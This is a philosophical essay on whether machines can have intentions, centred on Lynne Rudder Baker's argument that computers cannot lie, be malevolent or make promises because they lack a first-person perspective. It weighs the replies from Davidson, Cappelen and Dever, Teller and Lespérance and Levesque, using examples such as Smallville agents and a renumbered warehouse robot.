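# Can machines have intentions? The arguments that computers cannot lie, try to avoid mistakes, be malevolent or make promises

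## What an intention is, and why lying and promising seem to need one

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something. A person who intends to leave has stopped weighing whether to go and will go unless something gets in the way. Philosophers have long asked what this state consists in, and since the arrival of computers some have asked whether a machine could be in it. The question matters because many ordinary activities seem open only to beings that can intend. Lying seems to be one of them, since nobody accuses a broken clock of lying when it shows the wrong time.

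In *Why Computers Can't Act*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) argued that computers cannot lie, because lying involves an intent to deceive. In her view, they also cannot try to avoid mistakes, because that involves intending to conform to some rule about what is correct. They cannot be malevolent, because that requires wicked intentions. Nor can they make assertions, ask questions or make promises. These are speech acts, things people do in saying something, which Baker took to be a kind of intentional action. She gave each point only about a clause of argument because she thought she had already shown that computers have no intentions, on the ground that an agent must be able to think "I shall".

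### Wanting, predicting and being about something

Suppose Nina has wanted to repaint her kitchen for months. Even if that desire is stronger than any competing one, she does not yet intend to paint while she is still making up her mind. Once she decides to paint on Saturday, she treats the question as settled, buys the paint and turns down a lunch invitation for that day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), philosophers largely agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense of being moved towards it, which includes doing a duty reluctantly. But a person can want to do something without intending to do it. Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as plans, points out that even a predominant desire need not involve any commitment to act.

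Prediction is harder to separate from intention, because English uses the same words for both. "I am going to paint the kitchen" normally expresses an intention, while "I am going to be sick" is a prediction. In *Intention* (1957), the starting point for most later work on the subject, Elizabeth Anscombe distinguished the two by how a speaker would justify them. People justify a prediction with evidence that it will come true. Nina, asked why she is going to paint, instead gives her reason for painting, which is that she dislikes the walls.

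Anscombe also imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word, but Michael Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on her book, explains that if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. An intention works like the shopper's list and a prediction like the detective's.

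Intending to do something and predicting that one will do it may still be connected. Many philosophers hold that anyone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, and a few identify intention with a kind of belief. Paul Grice noted that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". But predicting one's own behaviour isn't enough for intending it. A printer can display a warning, usually accurate, that it will run out of ink in twenty pages, and nobody thinks it intends to run out.

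Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for aboutness, the property of representing or standing for something. Nina's belief that the walls are yellow is about the walls, and so are her dislike of them and the note she leaves for the decorator. An intention to paint the kitchen also has this property, since it is about the kitchen. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* distinguishes intentionality from intending. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have aboutness, whereas intending is one specific state with a distinctive part in causing actions. Showing that some state inside a robot is about its battery therefore does not by itself show that the robot intends anything. For the sake of argument, Baker allowed computers internal states with propositional content (the kind of content a that-clause reports, as in "that the battery is low"), but she still denied them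 intentions.

### Anscombe's three forms

Anscombe opened her book by noting that intention takes three forms, and Nina's plan to paint her kitchen involves all of them. On Wednesday, Nina intends to paint the kitchen on Saturday, though she has not started. This is intention for the future. On Saturday morning, she drags the table into the hall to get at the walls, and getting at the walls is the intention with which she acts. Dragging the table is also an intentional action, though scratching the floor as she does so is not.

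Anscombe picked out intentional actions by asking "Why?" in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. If Nina is asked why she is dragging the table, she can give a reason. If she is asked why she is scratching the floor, she may say that she did not know she was, in which case the question does not apply. Some replies are harder to classify. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains why the accident happened, but it gives a cause rather than a reason for acting.

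The question "Why?" can also be asked of each answer in turn. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to work a pump, which fills a house's water tank with poisoned water and poisons the people who live there. If he is a murderer, he can answer "Why?" about each step by naming the next. If he merely knows about the poison, and says that he didn't care about it and was just doing his job, then on Anscombe's account the poisoning is not one of his intentional actions. Bratman and Gilbert Harman would count it as intentional, as a side effect he foresaw, but would agree that he never intended it.

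Philosophers still dispute what ties the three forms together. The usual view treats intention as a mental state and explains the other two forms by it, so that Nina drags the table intentionally because a state she was already in on Wednesday is now guiding what she does. Some of Anscombe's followers deny that intention is a mental state and say that someone who intends to paint is already, however slightly, on the way to painting. So on the usual view one would look in a machine for an inner state with the right effects, and on the rival view for a stretch of behaviour that fits together as the pursuit of something.

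Lying and promising seem to need intentions because we judge both by what the speaker intended. Suppose Nina tells her landlord, "I am going to paint the kitchen on Saturday." Anscombe observed that such a sentence can turn out false in two ways. Nina may have been lying, with no intention of painting the kitchen, or she may have intended to paint it and then broken her wrist on Friday. Her words are the same in both cases, and the kitchen is still unpainted, so whether she lied depends on her intention when she spoke. Any complaint the landlord has is about that intention. If she promised him, it also decides whether she promised in good faith.

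A more general reason comes from Donald Davidson's view that an action is something an agent does that is, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on action, "intentional under some description". Lying and promising are actions, so on this view there must be some intention behind each. But it need not be an intention to do the thing under every description. The indifferent man at the pump intended to pump water, and this is enough to make the poisoning something he did. Davidson's principle therefore guarantees some intention in every lie, but it would take a further argument to show that this must be an intention to deceive.

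### The machines in question

Baker used "program" in an older sense, to mean a set of instructions that a computer carries out in sequence. One of her examples was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd presented in a 1972 book. It exchanged typed English sentences with its user about a small world of toy blocks, following rules that Winograd had written himself.

A robot that senses and plans is a different sort of candidate for having intentions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (Christian List, 2025) quotes a textbook definition of artificial intelligence as the study of agents that "receive percepts from the environment and perform actions". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot whose task is to chop an onion. If someone has moved the knife, the robot should fetch it from its new place before it starts to chop. A machine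 that can only repeat a fixed sequence of movements would go through the chopping motions without the knife.

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to continue text and usually train further to answer questions and act as an assistant. Chatbots run on such models. By itself, a language model has no memory of anything that has happened since its training. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that it computes an output from an input, so any later information has to be in the input. A chatbot can follow a conversation only because software feeds the earlier turns back in.

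A language agent is a language model inside software, called a harness, that composes the model's inputs, stores results, runs other programs and calls the model repeatedly without a person steering each step. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe an early set of such agents, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent began with a written backstory. The software logged what the agent observed, had the model pick out what was important and plan the next day, and let the plan change as things happened. One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and used their replies in the arrangements. If an onlooker asks Anscombe's "Why?" about one of those conversations, the obvious answer is "to get the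 party organised". Much of the dispute is about whether that answer is literally true or only a convenient way of talking about software.

### One pattern of argument and two ways to resist it

Each item on Baker's list rests on an argument with the same skeleton:

1. Activity X requires intention Y.
2. Machines cannot have intention Y.
3. So machines cannot do X.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. For lying, Y is the intention to deceive, and for trying to avoid mistakes, it is the intention to conform to a rule. Baker did not need to argue for each incapacity separately, because she denied that machines can have any intentions. But if a machine can have even one, that general denial is false, and its defenders must argue about deceit, wickedness and the rest separately.

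One way to resist the argument is to deny that the activity requires the intention. The man at the pump, for example, poisons a household without intending to. Similarly, a man who borrows money and says "I promise" with no intention of repaying it has still made a promise, and his creditors will rightly hold him to it. So making a promise doesn't require the intention to perform it, though it might require some other intention. Baker herself allowed that dogs do things intentionally in a weaker sense, borrowed from Norman Malcolm, while denying that they can formulate the thoughts required for full agency. We can therefore also ask whether each activity on the list requires intention in the full sense or only in the sense that applies to dogs.

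The other way is to accept that the activity needs the intention and deny that machines lack it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) asks whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining whether they have robust internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the main theories of belief and desire and find that almost all suggest language agents can have both. For List, the question is whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, one that acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

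These arguments deserve to be taken seriously, but much of what they defend is belief and desire, and Nina had plenty of both on Friday night without intending anything. A defender of machine intentions also has to find something in the machine that counts as being settled on a course of action. The plans of the Smallville agents are the natural candidate, since they carry over from one day to the next and shape what the agent does. A bare language model has nothing quite like them.

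The answer need not be the same for everything on the list. Asking a question may require only a plan to find something out, while being malevolent seems to require much more, perhaps including some attitude to the victim. One could reasonably think that a language agent can ask questions, that it can lie only if it has some understanding of what its listener believes, and that it cannot make promises because nobody could hold it to them.

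The claim that machines cannot lie is also ambiguous throughout the debate. It may mean that no machine could ever lie, or only that no existing machine does. Baker meant the stronger claim, and she knew of the weaker one. Keith Gunderson, another philosopher who wrote about minds and machines, would have advised agnosticism, since computers may lack the capacity now but we don't know what later hardware will make possible. Baker rejected this compromise and concluded that a computer "can never have a will of its own".

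The claim that no machine will ever intend anything needs different evidence from the claim that existing machines don't. A survey of every computer running in 1981 could not establish the first claim, which needs an argument about what intending is and what any machine must lack. A single machine with a single intention would refute it. The second claim is empirical and can go out of date. Something similar seems to be happening with belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well one can predict a model's outputs by inferring an underlying belief. They found that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and that such predictions generally worked better for more capable models. Belief is not intention, and "usefully described" is weaker than "literally has". But a sceptic who says that present machines have no such states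 now has to specify which machines and at what date.

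## Baker's argument: an agent must be able to think "I shall"

Baker's argument that no machine will ever intend anything has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Only a being with an irreducible first-person perspective can form intentions.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

An agent here is anything that performs actions. A first-person perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, not only as someone who fits a name or description. Baker called this perspective irreducible because she held that no number of thoughts about oneself by name or description amounts to it.

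Baker's conclusion follows from her premises, but it is weaker than her title. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, points out that machines might lack something today and acquire it later. Premise 3 as Baker worded it therefore shows only that machines are not agents, when she meant to show that they cannot be. Berkich strengthens it to the claim that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective. This is clearly what she had in mind, because she argued that nobody could program such a perspective. That argument concerns only machines, but premises 1 and 2 are about agents in general, so we can test them on human beings.

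Baker offers premise 1 as "simply a matter of definition". Only agents perform actions, and an agent is a being that can form intentions. On her view, someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without ever telling herself so, provided she is capable of the thought. This definition of an agent may be narrower than the ordinary idea of acting, and Larry Hauser has argued that things can act without intending anything. The dispute affects the claim in Baker's title, that computers can't act, more than her list of things they can't do, because premises 2 and 3 alone imply that machines have no intentions.

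### Castañeda's account of intending

Premise 2 comes from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. As Baker reports his view, someone who intends to do something is disposed to think, and to endorse, a thought of the form "I shall do A". Nina still intends to paint her kitchen while she is asleep, because she only needs to be disposed to have the thought. Endorsement is required because she could think the words "I shall paint the kitchen" just to see how they sound, without having decided to paint it.

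Castañeda called the content of such a thought a practition, to distinguish it from a proposition. "I am going to be sick" expresses a proposition, which joins a subject to a predicate and is true or false. "I shall paint the kitchen" expresses a practition, which joins Nina to painting in a practical way and, unlike a prediction about herself, pushes her towards doing it. This is Castañeda's version of the difference between the shopper's list and the detective's.

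The account is useful to Baker because of the "I", which she holds no name or description can replace. Her evidence is largely linguistic. In the sentence "J. Johnson believes that he himself is wealthy", the words "he himself" are what Castañeda called a quasi-indicator. Somebody else uses them to report Johnson's belief, and they attribute to him a thought that he would express with "I". The sentence "J. Johnson believes that J. Johnson is wealthy" seems to mean the same thing.

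Baker uses a story to show that having a belief about someone who is in fact oneself differs from having that belief about oneself as oneself. Kidnappers seize J. Johnson, a multimillionaire, hit him on the head and leave him by a road in Vermont. He remembers nothing of his past and makes a meagre living on a sheep farm, where he reads newspaper reports about the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he doesn't believe that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, just as the papers report that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed. He now believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is a pauper. Since he can believe that J. Johnson is wealthy without believing that he himself is, and vice versa, these are different beliefs. Oedipus is another example. When he ordered his people to find the killer of Laius, he was thinking about the man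 who was in fact himself, but he was not thinking of himself as himself.

These cases concern belief, but Baker's argument is about intention. She thought the point also applied there, because the "I" in "I am wealthy" is the same "I" as in "I shall go home". We can adapt her story to intention. Suppose the farmer reads that J. Johnson's family want him back and thinks "J. Johnson must go home". He may write to the newspaper, but the thought gives him no reason to set off for New York until he also thinks "and that's me". Baker's own example is a man called Jones who intends to go home. His intention has to connect going home with himself as himself, and not with someone who merely happens to be Jones.

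If Castañeda is right about what intending is, premise 2 follows almost at once, since whoever cannot think "I" cannot think "I shall". Baker concedes that it would be a little hasty to stop there, because some intentions, such as the one in "Jake intends for Dan to go home", don't seem to involve an "I". She suggests that such a sentence is partly a prescription about what Dan should do and partly a report that Jake intends to do something himself that will lead to Dan's going home, perhaps to say "Dan, go home". She doesn't argue for this at length, but it is plausible, because if Jake had no thought of doing anything about it, we would say that he hoped Dan would go home.

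Baker also argues that any intention presupposes beliefs about oneself. Woodrow Wilson, for example, intended to make the world safe for democracy. She says he couldn't have intended this without believing that he himself had relevant abilities and was in a position to influence other nations, or if he had believed that the outcome was a foregone conclusion whatever he did. Some philosophers would also require Wilson to believe that success was within his power. Baker doesn't, because she wants to allow that young children who may not yet have the concept of causing something can have intentions.

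This argument doesn't depend on Castañeda, which is a point in its favour. But part of it is too weak to help Baker. Anything that has no beliefs about its future, such as a doorstop, meets the condition of not believing its future to be closed. Only the beliefs about one's own abilities and circumstances require an "I", and it isn't obvious that every intention needs them. A president planning a peace settlement surely has such beliefs, but a toddler reaching for a cup may not need to believe that she can reach it, even though she has to be able to.

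### Davidson's account and the caveman

Berkich accepts that Baker's challenge is serious, but he thinks Castañeda's account demands too much even of people. He prefers one from Donald Davidson that has no "I" in it. On this account, Nina drags the table with the intention of getting at the walls if three conditions hold. First, she is in favour of getting at the walls, which Davidson calls a pro-attitude. Second, she believes that she will get at them by dragging the table. Third, the pro-attitude and the belief cause her action in the right way.

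The last phrase is there because a desire and a belief can cause an action that achieves its aim only by luck. Suppose Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London". The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's desire and belief caused him to board, but he reaches England by luck. "The right way" has to exclude such cases, and nobody has found it easy to say how.

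Smith's case does not support the idea, which a defender of Baker might propose, that the "I" is what makes a causal route the right one. Smith could think "I shall fly to England" from check-in to landing, and fully endorse the thought, but the hijacker would still have got him there. Wayward causes are a difficulty for any theory that says intentions cause what people do.

A more serious limitation is that these conditions cover only the intention with which someone acts. On Wednesday, Nina intends to paint on Saturday but has done nothing about it yet, so her attitudes haven't caused any action. Castañeda's account handles this case easily. Someone who wants to drop Castañeda's "I" therefore still needs an account of intention for the future.

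Berkich also considers a reply Baker could make. Davidson's second condition includes a belief about the agent. Nina believes that *she* will get at the walls by dragging the table. If this means she believes that she herself will, the condition requires a first-person perspective after all. Berkich answers that the belief can be understood in two ways. An agent may think of itself as itself, or it may only have a belief about something that is in fact itself. For the second, the agent needs some way to represent itself, such as a mark on a map, but it doesn't need self-consciousness.

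J. Johnson's case shows why this answer is incomplete. On the farm he has many beliefs about a man who is in fact himself, but they don't move him to act as that man. So representing what is in fact oneself isn't generally enough, at least for people. Berkich's other suggestion is better. He says that when he forms an intention, he usually just believes that doing one thing will bring about another, and does it. On this view, Nina needs only the thought that moving the table will clear the way to the walls. The thought doesn't have to include her, because her thoughts can move only her own arms.

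His most vivid case is Thog the caveman, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. If Thog first had to think, with endorsement, "I shall climb this tree to avoid the sabre-toothed tiger", he would lose time and probably be killed. The case is less damaging than it looks, because Castañeda made intending a disposition to think "I shall", and Baker said explicitly that the thought need not be put into words. Neither view requires Thog to recite a sentence before he climbs, and Premise 2 requires only that he be *able* to think "I shall". Still, the case raises the question of what that ability contributes. If Thog climbs because he has seen the tiger and the tree, a cousin who could see and climb just as well but could never think "I" would have climbed the tree too.

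### François ducks under the table

In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue that agents like that cousin are possible. Their main example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation includes a belief he would express using "I". François believes that the bullet is heading for François and that he himself is François, so he concludes that it is heading for him. He doesn't want it to hit him and thinks that ducking will save him, so he ducks. Cappelen and Dever propose a shorter explanation. François believes that the bullet will hit François unless François ducks, and he wants it not to hit François, so François ducks. They claim that this could be the complete explanation of an action.

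To show how action could occur without first-person thought, Cappelen and Dever describe a creature with a great many intentions about what various people are to do and a fixed stock of actions it can perform. The creature acts only when one of its intentions matches an action in the stock. François's intention that François duck matches something his body can do, whereas an intention that Jones duck would match nothing. A possible creature is enough for their argument because they are denying that action *must* involve first-person thought, and they don't claim that people work like this.

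Defenders of first-person thought usually reply with a case that John Perry published in 1979, which Teller retells in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*. Perry follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn bag, not realising that he is that shopper. He could learn that the man in the loud shirt, the man in the mirror or even the man named Perry is making the mess, and still keep pushing his trolley. He stops only when he realises that *he* is making it. So it seems that information about who is doing what can't guide an agent until a first-person thought connects the agent with it.

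Stephan Torre gives a version with two people, which Cappelen and Dever quote. David's trousers catch fire while Susan stands nearby. Both believe that David's trousers are on fire, but David drops to the ground and rolls, while Susan runs for the extinguisher. Torre argues that because they act differently, they must believe different things, and the difference would be that only David thinks "my trousers are on fire". Dilip Ninan and José Luis Bermúdez have also argued that an explanation like the shorter one for François must leave something out.

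Cappelen and Dever reply that even if Torre is right about David and Susan, he has shown only that one action depended on a first-person belief, while their opponents need to show that every possible action does. The reply is logically fair, and it also counts against Baker, since premise 2 is about every possible intention. But it doesn't rebut the evidence from human cases, and humans are the only creatures that everyone agrees have intentions.

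Cappelen and Dever think François's belief about François moves his own legs, and not somebody else's, because of how he is built. They think an agent's success can depend on standing in the right relation to something without the agent having to represent that relation, though philosophers often assume otherwise. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain rate of change in the ball's apparent height stays constant. His visual system must be sensitive to this quantity, but he doesn't need any beliefs about derivatives. Similarly, a creature that acts on nearby things has to be near them, but it may not need to think "they are near me".

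Teller works out a design on which this would be true. He imagines robots of different colours on a grid of numbered squares, with mirrors on all sides so that each robot can see every robot, including itself. A message board shows one notice at a time, such as an order for the red robot to move to square B5 or an alert that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag. All the robots read the notice, but only the red one should respond. In one design, each robot has a register that holds the name of its colour, and it responds if the name on the board matches. In another, the robot has no register. It stamps its feet, checks in the mirrors which colour of robot is stamping, and responds if that colour is on the board. The method is reliable because only one robot moves at a time. Before patching its bag, the red robot represents only facts such as "the red robot is stamping its feet",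 and the wiring between its camera and its legs then triggers the response.

Objecting that the register is just an "I" under another name would undermine Baker's argument. If holding the word "red" in a register, or stamping and looking in a mirror, amounts to thinking of oneself as oneself, then machines can do it and premise 3 is false. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry about their robot Robbie, whose map of the world contains Robbie as one more object, labelled "R". They answer that if "first-person belief" means whatever belief gets an agent to act, then action requires first-person beliefs by definition, which is uninteresting.

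Her better reply is to deny that the robots act. Teller admits that he can't rule this out. If robots don't act, his examples show nothing about action. But he points out that the denial needs independent support. Perry's supermarket example can't provide it, because the robots handle the torn bag well without an "I". He adds that even if robots can't act on their own account, their designers can act through them, so a robot's movements would be real actions even though the robot has no "I". This doesn't undermine Baker's argument, because the intentions would then belong to the designers, who can think "I shall".

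In an example from Cappelen and Dever, Apple puts a new kind of screen on its phones because it wants a larger share of the market and believes that the screen will win customers from Samsung. They argue that a company could do this without any belief about itself as itself, and that one could even set up a company that was unable to have such beliefs. They think it is irrelevant that a company acts only through employees, who have first-person thoughts of their own, since the action is still Apple's. I think most readers will find the robot examples more persuasive, because Robbie has no people inside it who could have those thoughts.

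All these examples share a weakness, which is that they are about action, while premise 2 is about intention. François has beliefs and a desire. Robbie has a set of target maps, and when the world comes close enough to one of them, he acts to complete the match. Neither description includes anything like Nina's having settled the matter on Wednesday. Cappelen and Dever do talk of an intention that François duck, but Baker can reply as she did about Jake's intention: if François intends this and doesn't merely hope for it, he must intend to do something about it himself.

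In their best answer, they suggest that people are gods of very limited scope. A god who intends that there be a beer on the table needs no plan for getting it there, because intending it makes it so. Similarly, you can twitch a finger without working out where it is or what you will do to move it. If some intentions go straight into movement like this, they may not need an agent who thinks of herself as the one who will carry them out.

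That makes premise 2 doubtful but doesn't refute it. Premises 1 and 2 are more doubtful together, because they imply that nothing acts unless it can think "I". If the shorter explanation of what François did is complete, at least one of the premises is false. Baker could keep premise 2 by giving up her definition of an agent, but she would then have to allow that computers might act, though without intentions.

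### The dog and the bone

Baker later moved in this direction. According to Berkich, her papers of 1998 and 2011 and her 2013 book *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* divide the first-person perspective into a rudimentary stage and a robust one. In *Human Persons as Social Entities*, Baker defines the rudimentary stage as a nonconceptual capacity for intentional behaviour, which requires consciousness and intentionality. Human infants and many other mammals have it. The robust stage is the ability she had described in 1981 to conceive of oneself as oneself. It requires a concept of oneself, which she thinks only a language can supply.

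In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker illustrates the robust stage with her two-year-old niece, who at her birthday party found a cousin emptying her toybox and shouted "Dammit, Donald, mine!" The word "mine" interested Baker because the child evidently knew that the toys belonged to her, herself. Such a thought also requires ordinary concepts such as *toy*. Baker follows Wittgenstein in holding that only a shared language makes it possible to use a concept correctly or incorrectly.

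Her example of the rudimentary stage is a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. In a passage Berkich quotes from the 2013 book, Baker approximates the dog's practical reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog reasons from its own point of view, since "over there" means over there from where it is. But it has no concept of itself and needs none, because it is automatically at the centre of its world. Berkich says something very similar about people who simply see that one thing will lead to another and act.

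Baker accordingly recognised minimal agents, such as dogs and infants, alongside rational and moral ones. This is less of a reversal than it may seem, given what she had already granted dogs in 1981, when she also thought that some chimpanzees might have a rudimentary self-consciousness. But if a dog is an agent of any kind, the old argument has to change, because premise 2 is false if the dog forms an intention to dig, and premise 1 is false if it digs intentionally without forming one.

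In *First-Person Morality and the Role of Conscience*, Reichlin accepts the distinction between the stages but thinks Baker draws it too neatly. Within hours of birth, babies react more strongly when an experimenter touches their cheek than when they touch it themselves, and at four months they mostly reach only for things within their grasp. He takes this as evidence of a sense of self that begins well before language. Berkich complains that Baker never explains how children get from the rudimentary stage to the robust one, although nearly all of them do so without difficulty. If the change is gradual, some of the activities on Baker's list should arrive gradually too.

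Once Baker divides the first-person perspective into two stages, she can no longer dismiss the whole 1981 list at once, since some items may require the robust stage and others may not.

Baker's argument holds up most clearly for promising. Baker names signing contracts among the activities that would be literally impossible without the robust stage. Someone who promises to repay a loan on Friday has to understand that she herself is the person who will owe the money on Friday. If J. Johnson thinks that J. Johnson's promises are somebody else's, his creditors cannot rely on them.

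The argument probably also holds for malevolence, at least if malevolence is something we can blame a being for. Reichlin quotes Baker's claim in the 2013 book that nothing can be a moral agent without a robust first-person perspective. He agrees, arguing that moral thought is about what *I* should do and what kind of person I want to be. A dog that goes for the postman may fully mean to bite him, but we wouldn't seriously call her wicked.

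Baker's argument works less well for assertions and questions, given her own account of childhood. She says that a child first acquires concepts such as *water*, *ball* and *want*, and is only then ready for *mine*. So for a while the child can talk but has no concept of herself. A child at this stage who points and says "ball", or says "ball?" while looking round the room for it, seems to be telling people something or asking them something. Baker might answer that these are not yet full speech acts, but she would need a reason other than the child's inability to think "I", or she would be assuming what she set out to prove.

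Lying and trying to avoid mistakes fall somewhere in between. An intention to deceive could take the same form as the dog's reasoning: want him fooled; saying this will fool him; so say this. That reasoning contains no "I", although it does involve thinking about the other person's mind, which a dog may be unable to do. Baker grants that a dog sniffs around the place where it saw the bone buried, and one could describe this as trying to get it right. But in 1981 Baker spoke of intending to conform to a normative rule. If that means having the rule in mind as a rule, it requires concepts, which on her view require a language, but it doesn't follow that it requires a concept of oneself.

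These concessions help dogs and toddlers more than machines. In 1981 Baker had allowed computers thoughts for the sake of argument, so that all they lacked was an "I". Her later definition makes consciousness a condition of even the rudimentary stage, so a machine that isn't conscious doesn't reach the stage a dog does. Baker allows that a person's body could be silicon if it had mechanisms that did what our brains do, so the material isn't the obstacle.

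## Whether a machine can have a first-person perspective

Baker had to show that machines necessarily lack a first-person perspective, and her own assumptions in 1981 made this hard. She granted computers thoughts in a weak sense, and she defined thinking of one's thoughts as one's own in an equally weak sense. On her definition, something can do this if it can have internal states that it would express with an irreducible "I", such as "I am wounded". She therefore couldn't object that computers feel nothing, and had to argue that no state of a computer could have that kind of content.

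Baker was surely right that printing the word "I" does not prove that a machine has a first-person perspective. A label on a bottle of poison may read "Don't drink me", but nobody thinks the poison has a point of view. A computer that prints "pain" gives no evidence that it is in pain, and Baker thought that "I" on a screen was no better evidence of a self.

### The gap between "he" and "I"

Baker's main argument is that nobody could program a first-person perspective. Programming an "I" thought would require a rule for getting from facts about some person or machine to a thought about oneself. She thought there was no such rule, because people don't have one either. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, yet he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. No fixed amount of further information would have forced him to. When he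 did work it out, he relied on things he already believed about himself. So someone who starts with no first-person beliefs can never infer one, and Baker thought a computer starts with none.

Baker is right that first-person beliefs can't be inferred from third-person facts alone, as J. Johnson's case shows. But if inference were the only way to get first-person beliefs, people would have none, because each would depend on an earlier one. Baker's niece presumably could not think "mine" at birth, and by the age of two she could. She must have acquired that ability some other way, which Baker doesn't explain. The argument rules out machines only if they couldn't go through anything similar; otherwise it would rule out children too.

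Baker could reply that everything a computer does follows rules, whereas a child's development doesn't. But this reply uses "rule" in two senses. People use rules of inference to get from things they believe to a further belief. A computer's rules specify how its circuits change from one state to the next, and many of those changes aren't inferences at all. A digital camera that adjusts to dim light follows rules without drawing any conclusion about itself. Oedipus's failure shows that no rule of inference leads to "I", but it isn't evidence about what changes in circuits could produce.

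Berkich thinks Baker's argument goes wrong in its picture of programming. He recalls a child's wind-up car with interchangeable plastic disks. Notches around a disk's edge worked a lever that steered the car, so a different disk "programmed" a different route. If all machines were like this, they would have only the information their programmers put in. But Berkich imagines a car with an echo-locator that cuts new notches in its own disk as it meets obstacles, and another that adjusts its notches depending on whether it is getting closer to a goal. Programs can also evolve by mutation, with the failures discarded, and they can write other programs. He quotes Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that engineers build something like a child's mind and then educate it. Language models come closer to this than SHRDLU did, because engineers write the learning procedure and training determines what the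 model does.

More sources of information don't by themselves get a machine across Baker's gap, and Berkich grants that nobody knows how to program an irreducible first-person perspective. But the echo-locator helps more than he claims. Its reading means something like "obstacle thirty centimetres ahead", and "ahead" means ahead of this car. Lespérance and Levesque (1990) make the same point about robots in general in *Indexical Knowledge in Robot Plans*, where they argue that perception supplies knowledge relative to the perceiver. So a machine with sensors doesn't have to infer an "I" from third-person facts. This gives the car at most the perspective of Baker's dog, but it removes her reason for thinking that a machine must begin on the third-person side of the gap.

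Baker also borrowed an argument from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that which facts are relevant depends on the situation, and that no set of rules can fully describe a situation. This was a serious problem for SHRDLU, because Winograd had to write everything down. It is much less of a problem for language models, which cope with conversations without anyone having listed the relevant facts in advance.

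### A robot that doesn't know it is unit 7

Baker also claimed that no report of a computer's state needs a quasi-indicator such as "he himself", since "Q believes that it is overheating" means no more than "Q believes that Q is overheating". Similarly, a self-defrosting refrigerator just defrosts a refrigerator that is in fact itself. She added that better hardware would make a difference only if it enabled a computer to get into a situation like J. Johnson's, which we can't describe without first-person language.

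Suppose a technician in a warehouse renumbers a robot from unit 4 to unit 7 but forgets to update the number in its memory. The next morning, a message board shows "unit 7 has a low battery". The robot's job includes helping stranded machines, so it reads this and sets off with a cable to find unit 7. On the way it passes a mirror and sees a robot with a 7 on its side, moving exactly as it moves. It corrects the number in its memory and heads for the charger.

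"The robot believes that unit 7 has a low battery" is true the whole time, so it can't express what changed at the mirror. "The robot believes that it itself has a low battery", which contains the quasi-indicator "it itself", becomes true only at the mirror.

Baker could answer that we can describe the change without one. The stored number went from 4 to 7, and this triggered the routine for going to the charger. Teller describes his robots this way, and his account of the mechanism is complete. But a good enough neuroscientist could presumably also describe what happens in J. Johnson's brain when his memory returns without writing "he himself", and Baker wouldn't conclude that Johnson has no first-person perspective. We should compare a report of Johnson's beliefs with a report of the robot's beliefs. Someone who denies that robots believe anything can still reject the example, but their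 objection then depends entirely on that denial, which Baker had set aside.

Lespérance and Levesque needed something like a quasi-indicator for a practical reason. They wanted to specify what a robot has to know in order to be able to do something. Logicians usually represent what someone knows by the set of possible worlds that her knowledge leaves open. Lespérance and Levesque use triples (w, a, t) instead, each made up of a world, an agent and a time, so a robot's knowledge can also leave open which agent it is. In the simplest version of the warehouse case, the robot's knowledge before it reaches the mirror leaves open both of these:

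- (w, unit 4, 9 a.m.)
- (w, unit 7, 9 a.m.)

The world w is the same in both triples, and in it unit 7 has a low battery. The mirror rules out the triple with unit 4, so the robot learns which of the robots in that world it is. The formal language has a term, *self*, for the agent in the triple. In notation adapted from theirs, Know(LOW(unit 7)) holds before and after the mirror, but Know(LOW(*self*)) holds only after it.

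They prove a similar result about picking things up. Suppose a robot called *a* is on the same square as an object and is holding nothing. If it knows that there is an object *here* and that it is holding nothing, it is able to pick something up. If it knows only that there is an object where *a* is, this doesn't follow, because it may not know that it is *a*.

Lespérance and Levesque gave a longer account in *Indexical Knowledge and Robot Action* (1995). According to *Quasi-Indexicals and Knowledge Reports* (Rapaport, Shapiro and Wiebe, 1997), they state that *self* behaves like a quasi-indicator when it occurs inside a report of what an agent knows. Their theory of when robots can pick things up therefore includes a quasi-indicator, which Baker said no description of a computer would require.

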